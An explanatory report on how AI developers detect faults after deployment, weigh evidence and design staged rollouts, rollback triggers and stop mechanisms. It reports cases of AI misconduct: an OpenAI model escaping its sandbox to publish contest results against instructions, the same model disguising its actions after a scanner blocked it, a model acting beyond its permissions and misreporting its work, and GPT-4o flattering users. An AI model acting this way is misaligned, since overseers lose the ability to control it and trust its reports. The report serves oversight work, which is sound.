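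*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) compares kinds of fault rather than sources, using 36 public incidents and 14 composites built from anonymised incidents. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures, 72 hours for safety and compliance failures, and 720 hours (30 days) for evaluation failures. In 19 of the 36 public incidents, people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a complaint, without any alert.

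These numbers are weak evidence. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and a second expert checked only the class labels of 20 of them. The median for evaluation failures comes from five incidents. But the order is plausible, because a crashed server produces an error message and a wrong answer usually doesn't.

### The five sources side by side

In the table, M marks a figure from a study or public record, C marks a figure a company has stated about itself, and J marks a judgement based on the cases described earlier.

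| | Telemetry | Complaints | Incident reports | Red-team findings | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | 15 minutes for a single severe event (C) | 3 days (C) | 1 day for deepfakes, 170 days for self-driving cars (M) | 2 days after release (M) | 6 weeks to a published account (M) |
| Worst delay | 54 days (C) | 3 weeks (C) | No report after 83 days (M) | No limit if nobody tests for the fault (J) | A year for annual audits (J) |
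| Sensitivity | High for failures that somebody has defined (J) | High for unpleasant faults that affect many people (J) | Low (M) | High for easy jailbreaks, low for ordinary errors (J) | Moderate within the agreed scope (J) |
| False alarms | 11% of monitors' alarms in one cloud service (M), most raw flags for rare failures (J) | 6.6% of people's reports in the same service (M), most raw complaints (J) | Few about the harm, more about its cause (J) | Many before reproduction, few after it (J) | Few after review, more among early concerns (J) |
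| Coverage | Known kinds of failure (J) | Whatever users notice and dislike (J) | Visible harm (J) | Faults in the model more than in the system around it (J) | What the agreement covers (J) |
| Independence | Low (J) | High for public posts, lower for feedback inside the product (J) | High for reports by victims and journalists (J) | High for outsiders, lower for hired testers (J) | Moderate, because the developer controls access (J) |

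The judgement about red-team coverage comes from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), which argues that testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook those that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. The 83 days run from the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which the agency in charge had not noticed, to OpenAI's email.

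Most of the delay figures come from only one or two cases each, so the next case could easily be ten times faster or slower. The figures also start from different events. The 15 minutes are counted from a breach, the two days from a launch, and the six weeks from the end of an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

Published cases are also a biased selection. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). In Microsoft's internal records, monitors reported 61.7% of incidents. The two sources cover different kinds of incidents, but selection probably explains much of the gap, since a fault that a company catches in ten minutes seldom becomes news. Mumtaz and colleagues give a similar warning about their own sample.

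*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The harm must be detectable, people must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, and that record must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, which must fit its scope. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, 1.6% of harms would appear in the database. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that relying on news favours novel and emotive stories, so non-fatal technical faults are likely to be missing.

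Company accounts have a different bias, because companies choose which faults to describe. OpenAI and Anthropic explained the faults in GPT-4o and Claude after users complained. They did not have the same reason to write about faults that their telemetry caught before anyone noticed, so the table may make telemetry look less sensitive than it is. But OpenAI also chose to publish its 15-minute alert, and its usual alerts for comparable events may be slower.

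### Earlier warnings in drug safety

Drug regulators have a longer record of comparing sources. They rely on voluntary reports of side effects, which are few and can take a long time to become available, according to *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France*. Researchers have therefore tested whether patients' online posts give earlier warning.

*The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box* reviews 14 studies of drugs that later received new warnings or label changes, or left the market. Most of the studies found a meaningful signal in patients' posts three months to nine years before regulators acted. But because the drugs were chosen for their confirmed problems, it is hard to tell how often similar posts about safe drugs would raise false alarms.

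A broader review, *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, is less encouraging. Of the 60 studies it covered, nine found side effects earlier on social media than in other sources, and three concluded that routinely monitoring social media would not speed up detection. Few studies have looked at timing. *Utility of social media and crowd-intelligence data for pharmacovigilance* found 19 documents on the usefulness of such data, one of which focused on when the side effects came to light.

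Social media posts also describe milder problems than reports to regulators do. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared 998 posts about the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with 69,003 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the side effects involving pain, 2.5% of those in posts were serious, compared with 38.2% of those in FDA reports.

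Complaints about AI models may likewise give early warning of common, mild faults but few signs of rare, serious ones. Most of the studies that found social media useful relied on specialised health forums, which contain more patients' experiences and fewer unrelated posts. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is probably the feedback button inside the product. A three-month lead is worth much less for a model than for a drug, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

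### Turning a signal into a probability

The likelihood ratio, which the sequential tests applied to counts of failures, can measure how strongly any signal points to a fault:

likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if there is a fault / probability of the signal if there is none

For a source that either raises an alarm or does not, the ratio for an alarm is the source's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate. For example, if complaints surge in 50% of weeks when a model has a serious fault and in 10% of weeks when it does not, the ratio is 5.

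To update a probability p, the developer converts it to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies the odds by the ratio. Suppose one earlier update in 50 had a serious fault, so the probability before any signal (the prior) is 2%. Complaints then surge, and later the developer reproduces a red-team finding with a ratio of 20. All these values are invented:

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of a fault |
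|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 2% |
| Surge of complaints | 0.10 | 9% |
| Surge and reproduced finding | 2.0 | 67% |

The probability thresholds for rolling back at once were 23% if decisive evidence would take one day and 11% if it would take ten. At 9%, the developer should keep the model in use while it investigates, and at 67% it should roll back in either case. The red-team finding alone would raise the probability to 29%, which is also above both thresholds.

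With a prior of 2%, a single signal needs a ratio of about 6 to reach the lower threshold and about 15 to reach the higher one. An error in the prior can matter as much as an error in the ratio. If one update in 20 had a serious fault, rather than one in 50, the same surge of complaints would raise the probability to 21%, and the developer should roll back instead of waiting ten days.

Anthropic's word-choice error in September 2025 shows how finding a fault in one model can raise the prior probability of a fault in another. After rolling back the change that affected Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same error and rolled back the change there too. A month earlier, a few such complaints might have looked like ordinary dissatisfaction. If knowing about the Haiku error raised the probability of a fault in Opus 3 to 30%, complaints that were five times as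 likely with a fault as without one would raise it to 68%.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but it is usually weak. If complaints do not surge in a given week, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the probability falls only from 2% to 1.1%. If a source with 95% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate raised no alarm, the probability would fall to 0.1%.

Every ratio must refer to the same fault, and the thresholds are based on a fault that does 100 units of harm a day. Reproducing a jailbreak proves that the technique works, but not that it does this much harm. If narrow jailbreaks are so common that testers can reproduce a jailbreak in 60% of models with a serious fault and in 30% of the others, the ratio is 2 instead of 20, and the finding would raise the probability of a serious fault from 9% to only 17%. The ratio must therefore account for the finding's severity,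 and a developer that counts all reproduced findings equally will roll back sound models.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the signals' likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent of each other both when there is a fault and when there isn't. If a single viral post can cause two signals, the second adds little evidence to the first.

Suppose the developer sees a surge of complaints and a surge of thumbs-down ratings. Each has a 50% chance of occurring in a week with a fault and a 10% chance in a week without one. If the developer treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 25 and the probability of a fault rises from 2% to 34%. But suppose users who read a viral post tend both to complain and to give bad ratings, so that when complaints surge, bad ratings also surge in 90% of weeks with a fault and 80% of weeks without one. The second ratio is then only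 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the combined ratio is 5.6. The correct probability is 10%, which is below both thresholds, so assuming independence would wrongly put it above both.

As with failure counts, users still on the old version provide a comparison, because a viral post may prompt them to complain too. Complaints sent before the post are also more informative than those sent after it.

Another option is to adjust the counts for public attention. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes, using Google searches to measure attention and the popularity of deepfake software to measure use. After the adjustment, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The adjustment can also hide a real fault, because serious faults attract attention.

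Several alarms may also be based on a single finding. The other companies' calls to US officials about Fable 5 were strong additional evidence if those companies had tested the model themselves, but added very little if they had only heard about Amazon's result.

Reassuring results can share a blind spot in the same way. Before the GPT-4o update, the offline tests and the A/B test both looked good, but neither could reveal sycophancy. Suppose the prior was 5% and the testers' unease had a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example. The probability would then be 14%, enough to justify delaying the update. If OpenAI had also halved the odds for each good result, the probability would have fallen to 3.8%, and the unease would have seemed unimportant.

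Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a measurement looks normal while the system is failing. Bajaj calls it incidental if a suitable check is possible but nobody has deployed it, and structural if no available signal could reveal the fault. Sycophancy was an incidental case, since OpenAI began adding tests for it after the rollback. Another test of the old kind would have added almost no information about sycophancy, however many prompts it used.

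A source that detects faults in a different way from the others is therefore worth more than its ratio alone indicates. Drug researchers have combined the FDA's voluntary reports with medical records, insurance claims and internet searches. A news story might prompt more people to report a side effect or search for it, but should have less influence on what hospitals record.

### When to wait for a slower source

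Waiting for another source is worthwhile only if its evidence could change the decision and would arrive before the deadline. The benefit of a better decision must also outweigh the harm that occurs during the wait.

Suppose the new model is at 1% exposure and has a 20% probability of being faulty. An audit will take ten days to establish whether it is, but a red team can run a one-day check that catches 90% of such faults and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. A faulty model fails five times a day. Each day of withholding a sound model is as bad as 0.5 failures, and a needless switch is as bad as one failure. Both figures are the earlier ones scaled down to 1% exposure.

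A positive check would raise the probability to 82%, and a clean one would reduce it to 2.6%, so the developer would roll back after one result and not after the other. The expected losses over the ten days are:

| Choice | Expected loss, in serious failures |
|---|---|
| Leave the model in use until the audit | 10 |
| Roll back now | 4.8 |
| Wait one day for the check, then decide | 2.1 |

The last figure is the sum of 1.0 from the day of waiting, 0.9 from faults that the check misses and 0.2 from its false alarms. Waiting for the check would be better than rolling back at once as long as the check took no more than four days. The deadline at this exposure is 20 days, so the result would arrive in time.

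At full exposure, all these losses are 100 times as large, and waiting one day would still have the lowest expected loss. But a faulty model would fail 500 times during that day, which exceeds the developer's limit of 100. To stay within that limit, the developer would have to reduce exposure before using the check.

Suppose the probability of a fault is already 67% and the developer is considering waiting for another week of complaint data. Complaints would be high in 60% of weeks with a fault and 30% of weeks without one. A high count would raise the probability to 80%, and a low one would reduce it to 54%. Both are well above the 23% threshold for rolling back, so the developer would roll back either way. Even at 1% exposure, waiting for the data would add an expected 23 serious failures.

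To lower the probability of a fault from 67% to below 23%, a result would have to be about seven times as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one. A thorough audit might produce such a result, but a weekly count of complaints could not. Before waiting, the developer can write down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing in every case, it should act now.

### How developers can measure their own delays

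Figures from other companies are a poor substitute for a developer's own, which it can get by replaying past incidents, planting test cases and timing each stage of its past responses.

In a replay, the developer runs the records of an old incident through its current monitoring in their original order and notes when the first alarm goes off. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face break-in. A replay tends to overstate how fast and sensitive the monitoring is, because the developer has usually improved it with that incident in mind. It also leaves out the time people need to notice an alarm among all the others and decide what to do.

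The developer can reduce the effect of hindsight by adjusting its monitoring on older incidents only, then testing it by replaying newer ones. It should also replay ordinary weeks, because monitoring that detects every old incident may raise an alarm every day. A small number of incidents leaves the monitoring's sensitivity uncertain. If it detects ten out of ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, even assuming that future faults resemble past ones.

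Planted cases test the people as well as the software. The developer adds artificial failures to the live records without telling the reviewers, and measures how long each failure takes to reach someone who can act. It can test other sources the same way, for example by sending a made-up complaint through the feedback button on a Friday evening or a jailbreak report through the public submission form. It could also give auditors a model with a deliberate fault.

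If reviewers find 48 of 60 planted failures, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. This probably overstates their sensitivity to real faults, because planted failures tend to be familiar kinds and are often too obvious. Reviewers who learn to recognise the tests may also handle them faster than real cases. Planted complaints measure only the delay after a complaint arrives, so they leave out users who never complain.

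The developer can use the records of each past incident to reconstruct the six moments from the start of the fault to the correction, and the intervals between them show where the time went. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates on faults in Claude, shows why the end point is hard to choose. On 12 September, Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations for each, and on 17 September it declared the incident resolved. It had deployed the fix for misrouted requests on 4 September, but the fix did not fully reach Amazon's cloud service until 18 September. Measured from the start of the investigation in late August, the response to that fault took about one week or about three, depending on the end point. The developer should choose one definition in advance and use it for every incident.

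Past responses also make detection look faster than it is, because they include only the faults that were found. Suppose a developer found four faults after 1, 2, 3 and 6 days, an average of 3 days. If two more faults have gone unnoticed for 60 days, the average for all six is at least 22 days. Whenever the developer finds an old fault, it should record the full delay.

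## Designing monitoring and rollback around the delays

A developer that has measured its own delays can match each source of evidence to the decisions it can inform in time. For example, an audit that is too slow to prompt a rollback may still arrive soon enough to change the next launch.

### Matching each source to a decision

| Time available | Decision | Sources that can arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
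| Seconds | Block an answer or pause a task | Classifiers that run during the conversation |
| Minutes to hours | Reduce exposure, switch off a tool, suspend an account | Telemetry alerts that go to someone on duty |
| Days | Roll back the model | Complaints, reproduced red-team findings, comparisons between versions |
| Weeks to months | Launch the next model, change procedures | Audits, evaluators' reports, most incident reports |

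Once the model has produced a harmful answer, only blocking that answer can prevent a failure. Suppose the classifier in the hypothetical service checked every answer before the user saw it and blocked those it flagged. With 80% sensitivity, it would reduce serious failures at full exposure from 500 a day to 100 and extend the decision deadline from 4.8 hours to 24. But it would also block about 50,000 harmless conversations a day, so the developer would probably use it only where a single answer can do grave harm.

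This classifier cannot recognise the 100 remaining failures, so running it again on the stored records would not find them. The second check has to work differently. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes such an arrangement. Classifiers that run during a conversation must be quick and use little computing power, so the company runs more powerful ones afterwards to look for jailbreaks.

Anthropic also planned to run these slower classifiers on its bug bounty, where it knows people are trying to get past the safeguards and can count how many the classifiers detect. This is a harder test than planted failures because the attackers invent their own methods.

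Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without real-time blocking because their work requires it. For these customers, the company relies on slower sources of evidence. It pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt organisations, since an attacker who stole one could also use the models without blocking.

### What a staged release buys

Comparing the new version with the old one costs about 47 failures at any exposure, because higher exposure brings the data and the failures sooner in equal measure. (The old version would have failed about 24 times in as many conversations, so only half of the 47 are due to the fault.)

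Human delays are different, because an engineer needs as long to confirm a fault at 1% exposure as at 100%. A 24-hour rollback costs about 500 failures if the model stays at full exposure throughout, and 5 if it stays at 1%:

| Exposure | Time for the comparison | Failures during the comparison | Failures during a 24-hour rollback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 days | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| 5% | 1.9 days | 47 | 25 | 72 |
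| 10% | 23 hours | 47 | 50 | 97 |
| 50% | 4.5 hours | 47 | 250 | 297 |

For exposure e and a response time of T days, the total is

failures = 47 + 500 × e × T

With a limit of 100 failures, the exposure e can be at most 0.106/T, with T in days. That allows 10.6% exposure for a one-day response and 85% for a three-hour one. If an alarm can also go unread from Friday evening to Monday morning, the one-day response becomes 88 hours and the maximum exposure falls to 2.9%.

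To reduce the 47 failures, the developer must either reach a conclusion from fewer failures or detect more of those that occur. If it already knows the old version's failure rate, Wald's test needs about 11 failures on average, and the always-valid test about 18. Poor detection increases the number. When the developer can count only the failures that pass two reviews and a human check, the comparison takes 13 days at 1% exposure, and users experience about 65 failures.

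A slow rollout also allows more time to gather evidence from sources that do not depend on traffic. Finding a jailbreak takes a tester as many hours at 1% exposure as at full exposure. Two weeks at 1% give testers two weeks to work, during which 70 failures occur. But if only 1% of users have the model, most outside testers don't have it either, so the developer should give them access separately.

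### What small stages miss

A small stage can easily miss a rarer fault. Suppose the new model has a second fault that appears once in 10 million conversations. Ten days at 1% exposure produce 5 million conversations, with a 61% chance that the fault appears in none of them. The developer would have to stay at 1% for 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At full exposure, the same fault appears about five times a day. The developer will probably discover even a serious fault this rare only after the full release, so monitoring should stay as close then as it was during the earlier stages.

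A fault can also be rare among early users but common elsewhere. Early users may be enthusiasts who use the model mainly for programming, while the fault appears mainly in, say, medical questions in Portuguese. If such questions make up 2% of all traffic but 0.1% of early users' traffic, the developer sees about a twentieth of the failures it would see in a representative sample of the same size.

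Random assignment largely solves this among ordinary users. Business customers who have pinned their software to the old version won't be in the sample, so they need a small stage of their own when they switch. Each stage should also last at least a week if the failure limit allows it, because people use these services differently at weekends.

Attackers may also be absent from an early release stage. A criminal has little reason to look for jailbreaks in a model that only a few selected partners can reach. A month with little observed misuse among partners is therefore weak evidence about misuse after a public launch.

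### Triggers and the authority to act

Before each stage, the developer can write down which evidence will lead to which correction. Once the launch has begun, the people reading the signals usually want it to succeed, and an inconvenient number is easy to explain away. A useful trigger names:

- the signal, and the level it must reach
- the correction
- the person who orders it, and a deputy
- the time limit
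- what happens if nobody has decided by then

Triggers can also cover vague evidence. The developer could agree in advance that if two of ten testers feel something is wrong, the release waits until somebody has found out why. Such a rule might have helped before the GPT-4o update, when OpenAI had to weigh testers' unease against good test results on the day of the decision.

The last item in the list matters because a plan can fail when it is unclear who or what was supposed to act. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff had to stop a training run by hand.

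O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling the responsible team on a security operations centre, which typically monitors a company's systems around the clock. Night cover matters more as exposure increases. If the only person with authority is asleep for eight hours, the new model fails 167 times at full exposure but fewer than two times at 1%. A developer could staff the first stages only during the day and pay for night shifts in later stages. It can also start each larger step early in the week, when the most people are available.

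A junior employee should be able to reduce exposure without permission, since a mistaken reduction only gives users the older model for a few hours. Raising exposure again should require a senior employee, because a mistake there can cause more harm than the limit allows before the next meeting.

### Partial corrections and a standby version

A developer that suspects a fault can reduce exposure from 100% to 10% while it investigates. This prevents 90% of the harm and still provides telemetry, though at a tenth of the rate. The developer can also correct the part of the service where the fault appears, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 with a new classifier.

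A pause can be partial and can be lifted in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI let some training and evaluation of Astra continue because that work met stricter security rules. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to systems that met the rules, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

To reduce exposure quickly, the developer needs the old version ready to take the traffic. This adds no cost during the early stages of a rollout, when the old version still serves almost everyone. At full exposure, the developer would need enough computing capacity for both versions, which could nearly double the cost of running the service. It could pay for the extra capacity for the first few days after full release, then give it up as evidence accumulates.

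Without spare capacity, the developer must reload the old version onto servers that are running the new one. If this takes three hours and exposure falls steadily from 100% to 10%, the new model fails about 34 times during the switch. If the old version is already running and the switch takes ten minutes, the new model fails three or four times.

The old model also needs its old system prompt, classifiers and tool connections. If those have changed since the release, the rollback would give users a combination that nobody has tested. Rehearsing the rollback during a small rollout stage would reveal this problem with little disruption and let the developer measure how long the switch takes.

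### Keeping records long enough

A service that deletes conversations after 30 days can lose the evidence needed to tell whether a fault began with the release or with a later change.

Keeping every conversation for a year would solve this but expose users to far more risk from leaks and misuse. The developer can get most of the benefit by recording the model version, server group, time and classifier score for each conversation, without the text or the user's identity. At 200 bytes each, records for 50 million conversations a day take up 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

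These records can show when a known kind of failure became more common, but staff need some of the text to search for a new kind. If the developer kept one conversation in 1,000, with users' agreement, it would collect 50,000 a day. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, like the early misrouting in Claude, would appear in about 400 of them. The invented service's serious failure would appear once every two days, so the sample would be little help with rare faults.

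The developer can also let staff suspend deletion of the conversations related to an alarm as soon as it goes off. Those conversations then remain available throughout the investigation, while other users' conversations still expire on schedule.

### Turning missed faults into tests

Once a developer knows the circumstances of a failure, it can test for that failure with far fewer trials. If a prompt triggers the invented service's serious failure in 10% of attempts, the developer would need 29 attempts instead of 300,000 random conversations.

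OpenAI did this with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two kinds of failure. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour, the model found a way out of its sandbox and published its method. Earlier models had given up at this point.

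OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leak did little harm, but a published exploit would have been just as hard to take back.

In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing. Each step could pass a check that looks at one action at a time, so OpenAI's new monitor examines the whole sequence and can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

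Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low-severity. A model does not always repeat its mistake, so a replay without misbehavior may just be luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a limited group of users.

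OpenAI also found a cause: its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer.

Training a model on its past failures may teach it to avoid only those exact situations. The developer can guard against this by writing several variations of each incident and keeping some out of training. If the model improves only on the variations it was trained on, the fault is still there.

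### How fast a stop can be

Stopping a model can take less than a minute once someone has decided to act. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks jobs on its research infrastructure and can halt them. In a document of the same name, OpenAI reports that a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

OpenAI did not want the stop to depend on research code, which changes often and differs between teams. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system acts where models produce their output, a step every job has to go through. A job without current authorisation gets no further output. OpenAI says the 35-second delay comes from temporarily storing earlier authorisations, and it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

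CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin when the instruction arrives, so they include neither detection nor the decision. It adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job. In the invented service at full exposure, a 35-second stop adds 0.2 failures, and three hours of confirming and deciding add 62. A faster switch therefore prevents few failures unless the decision is also fast. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's training monitors can order a stop themselves.

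The announced system covers research. OpenAI's public service is more centralised and already has other ways to take models down, so the 35-second figure can't be used to estimate how long a public rollback would take. The public rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

The same difference affects what should happen when the safety system breaks. If Control Room becomes unavailable, it blocks all output for the research jobs it protects, and the researchers lose some time. A public service that did this would cut off every customer, so it would do better to switch to the old version automatically, which is another reason to keep that version ready.

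### Four decisions to hold a model back

Between February and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models at least twice:

| Decision | Evidence behind it | When the evidence arose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, February to June | The model's hacking abilities | Before wider release |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model, disclosed in July | Unwanted actions in internal use and an internal evaluation | After limited internal deployment |
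| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failure to stay within its permissions and to report its work well enough | Before public release |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, announced on 30 November | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Before general release of the models concerned |

#### The Mythos preview

Anthropic offered Mythos as a restricted preview before releasing it more widely because of what the model could do, rather than a fault that users had reported. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

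A restricted preview can produce evidence from use, because partners may find faults that the developer's own staff missed. But partners are poor substitutes for attackers, and Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. The statement does not name the tests or give failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the bar the model was. It also does not specify whether the evidence came from formal tests, use by staff, or both.

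Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up at the first obstacle, and persistence, which may lead it to do things that nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A developer that looked only at completed tasks could have mistaken its tendency to act without authorisation for an improvement, much as OpenAI's A/B test had favoured the flattering GPT-4o.

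#### Anthropic's November announcement

Anthropic's announcement combined three decisions that some reports did not distinguish. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because it found its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

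The six-week delay applies to the third decision, which moved the early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called this delay proactive and said no safety or security incident had caused it. Only the release pause is based on a stated finding, which concerns a safeguard. The finding may draw on experience with models already in use, but Amodei's explanation is unclear on this.

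The pause did not cover every model. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. It also objects that outsiders saw neither the original training date nor the standard that would end the delay.

None of these four decisions relied on complaints or telemetry from public use of the model that the company held back. The closest was evidence from internal use, which reached OpenAI early enough to inform its decision because only a limited group had access. Such evidence may be most useful to frontier companies at this stage, before customers depend on the model, because acting on it then disrupts little.

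### Incentives against acting

Amodei has called Anthropic's postponed launches "costly delays". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. According to Tech Trenches, before its shares began trading in November 2026, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue.

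Investors do not always punish a company for delaying a release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement. But a major index was adding the company that day, so funds tracking it had to buy the shares, and nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the pause. Delaying an unreleased model is also easier to present as responsible than withdrawing one that customers have paid for.

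Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage a rollback. A company that rolls back a model publicly admits that its earlier checks failed, but it may never have to explain a minor fault that it quietly leaves in place. Legal risk can also favor either choice. A company may fear that a correction will help people sue it, but its records of ignored warnings could be worse evidence against it.

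Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability in place, so that companies remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they comply with the new rules. In the earlier rollback example with a ten-day wait, if liability led a company to count half of the harm instead of a fifth, its threshold for rollback would fall from 38% to 19%. That is still above the 11% threshold it would use if it counted all of the harm.

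thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient, because companies' incentives do not match the public's. One reason is that courts act slowly and people can sue only for harm they know about. Those affected by the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have had nothing to sue over for months.

Amodei also proposes that regulators be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that fails safety requirements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A rule that binds every company would reduce their fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that regulators need written triggers as much as developers do, since Anthropic received an order with no explanation it could respond to.

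Another proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work. Fourteen days would have been too short to cover three past delays, while 60 days would have covered them all. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation into Claude's misrouted requests, METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in appeared 44 days after the attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion after 54 days.

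Amodei also calls for independent audits of companies' risk assessments. thezvi supports this but suspects that a determined company could game such a report without much difficulty. Outside evaluators embedded in the company could make this harder. Anthropic has now acted on its pledge to embed evaluators, and Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. These evaluators could confirm when a pause began and which condition ended it, which would answer part of Tech Trenches' objection without revealing the model.

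Companies can also change their internal incentives. If a manager's bonus depends on the launch date, someone else should decide whether a trigger has been met. Companies should not penalize staff for ordering a reasonable rollback that turns out to be unnecessary, because otherwise the next person on duty will wait for certainty before acting.

### A monitoring plan for the invented service

The plan assumes that a sound model fails as often as the old version, once in 200,000 conversations, and that a faulty one fails twice as often. If the model is faulty, a correction should take effect before it has failed 100 times. The developer uses the same classifier, second model and human check as before, which together confirm 72% of serious failures. It does not block answers automatically, because that would interrupt 50,000 harmless conversations each day.

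At 1% exposure, staff confirm 3.6 failures a day from a faulty model and 1.8 from a sound one. The always-valid test detects a faulty model in about five days on average, and within ten days about 90% of the time. In a typical case, the faulty model fails roughly 30 times before a 24-hour rollback is complete. A false alarm only returns 1% of users to the previous version.

Ten days at 1% and one day at 5% lead to at most about 75 expected failures before any response, and raise the chance of detection to about 97%. A longer second stage would detect slightly more faulty models but would leave too little of the limit for failures that occur during the response.

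At full exposure, the developer switches to the CUSUM method, which also detects faults that begin later. It updates the total every 14 minutes, and a total of 7.3 automatically cuts exposure to 10%. False cuts are then at least two weeks apart on average. The developer accepts this because staff can easily reverse a cut. It would want stronger evidence for an automatic full rollback. If a fault begins after the full release, the expected failures are:

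| Step | Time | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The total reaches 7.3 | 2.5 hours | 53 |
| People confirm the most recent failures | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Exposure falls to 10% | 10 minutes | 3 |
| Staff investigate and decide | 3 hours at 10% | 6 |
| All steps | about 6 hours | about 67 |

Reviewers have to read up to 860 flagged conversations a day, which takes 43 hours at three minutes each. Three reviewers must therefore be on duty at all times to keep the queue short. The old version must also be running with enough spare capacity to take 90% of the traffic.

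Under this plan, a faulty model has about a 3% chance of passing both small stages. It would have failed 75 times before reaching full exposure, and would probably exceed the limit before the next alarm. The developer can accept that risk or put more resources into detection.

In the plan below, the duty lead is the person on shift with authority to reduce exposure. Only the head of safety can approve an increase after an alarm.

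| Stage | Signals | Trigger | Correction and time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and partners, two weeks | Monitoring of whole sessions, testers' comments, red-team findings | One severe event, or two testers who feel something is wrong | No expansion until someone has found the cause | Head of safety |
| 1% of users, chosen at random, ten days | Confirmed failures, complaints sorted by severity, red-team reports | Likelihood ratio of 20, or a reproduced finding that staff grade as severe | Old version restored within 24 hours | Duty lead, in the daytime |
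| 5% of users, one day, starting on a Tuesday morning | The same signals, reviewed around the clock | The same | Old version restored within 3 hours; if there is no alarm, staff rehearse the switch | Duty lead, day and night |
| Full exposure, with 1% of users kept on the old version for comparison | Confirmed failures, updated every 14 minutes | CUSUM total of 7.3 | Exposure cut to 10% within 10 minutes | Automatic |
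| After an automatic cut | Flagged conversations, the comparison group, recent changes | No proof within 3 hours that the alarm is false | Full rollback | Duty lead; rollback goes ahead if nobody decides |
| Full exposure, slower signals | Complaints, red-team reports, evaluators' warnings | A surge of complaints | Investigation begins the same day | Duty lead |
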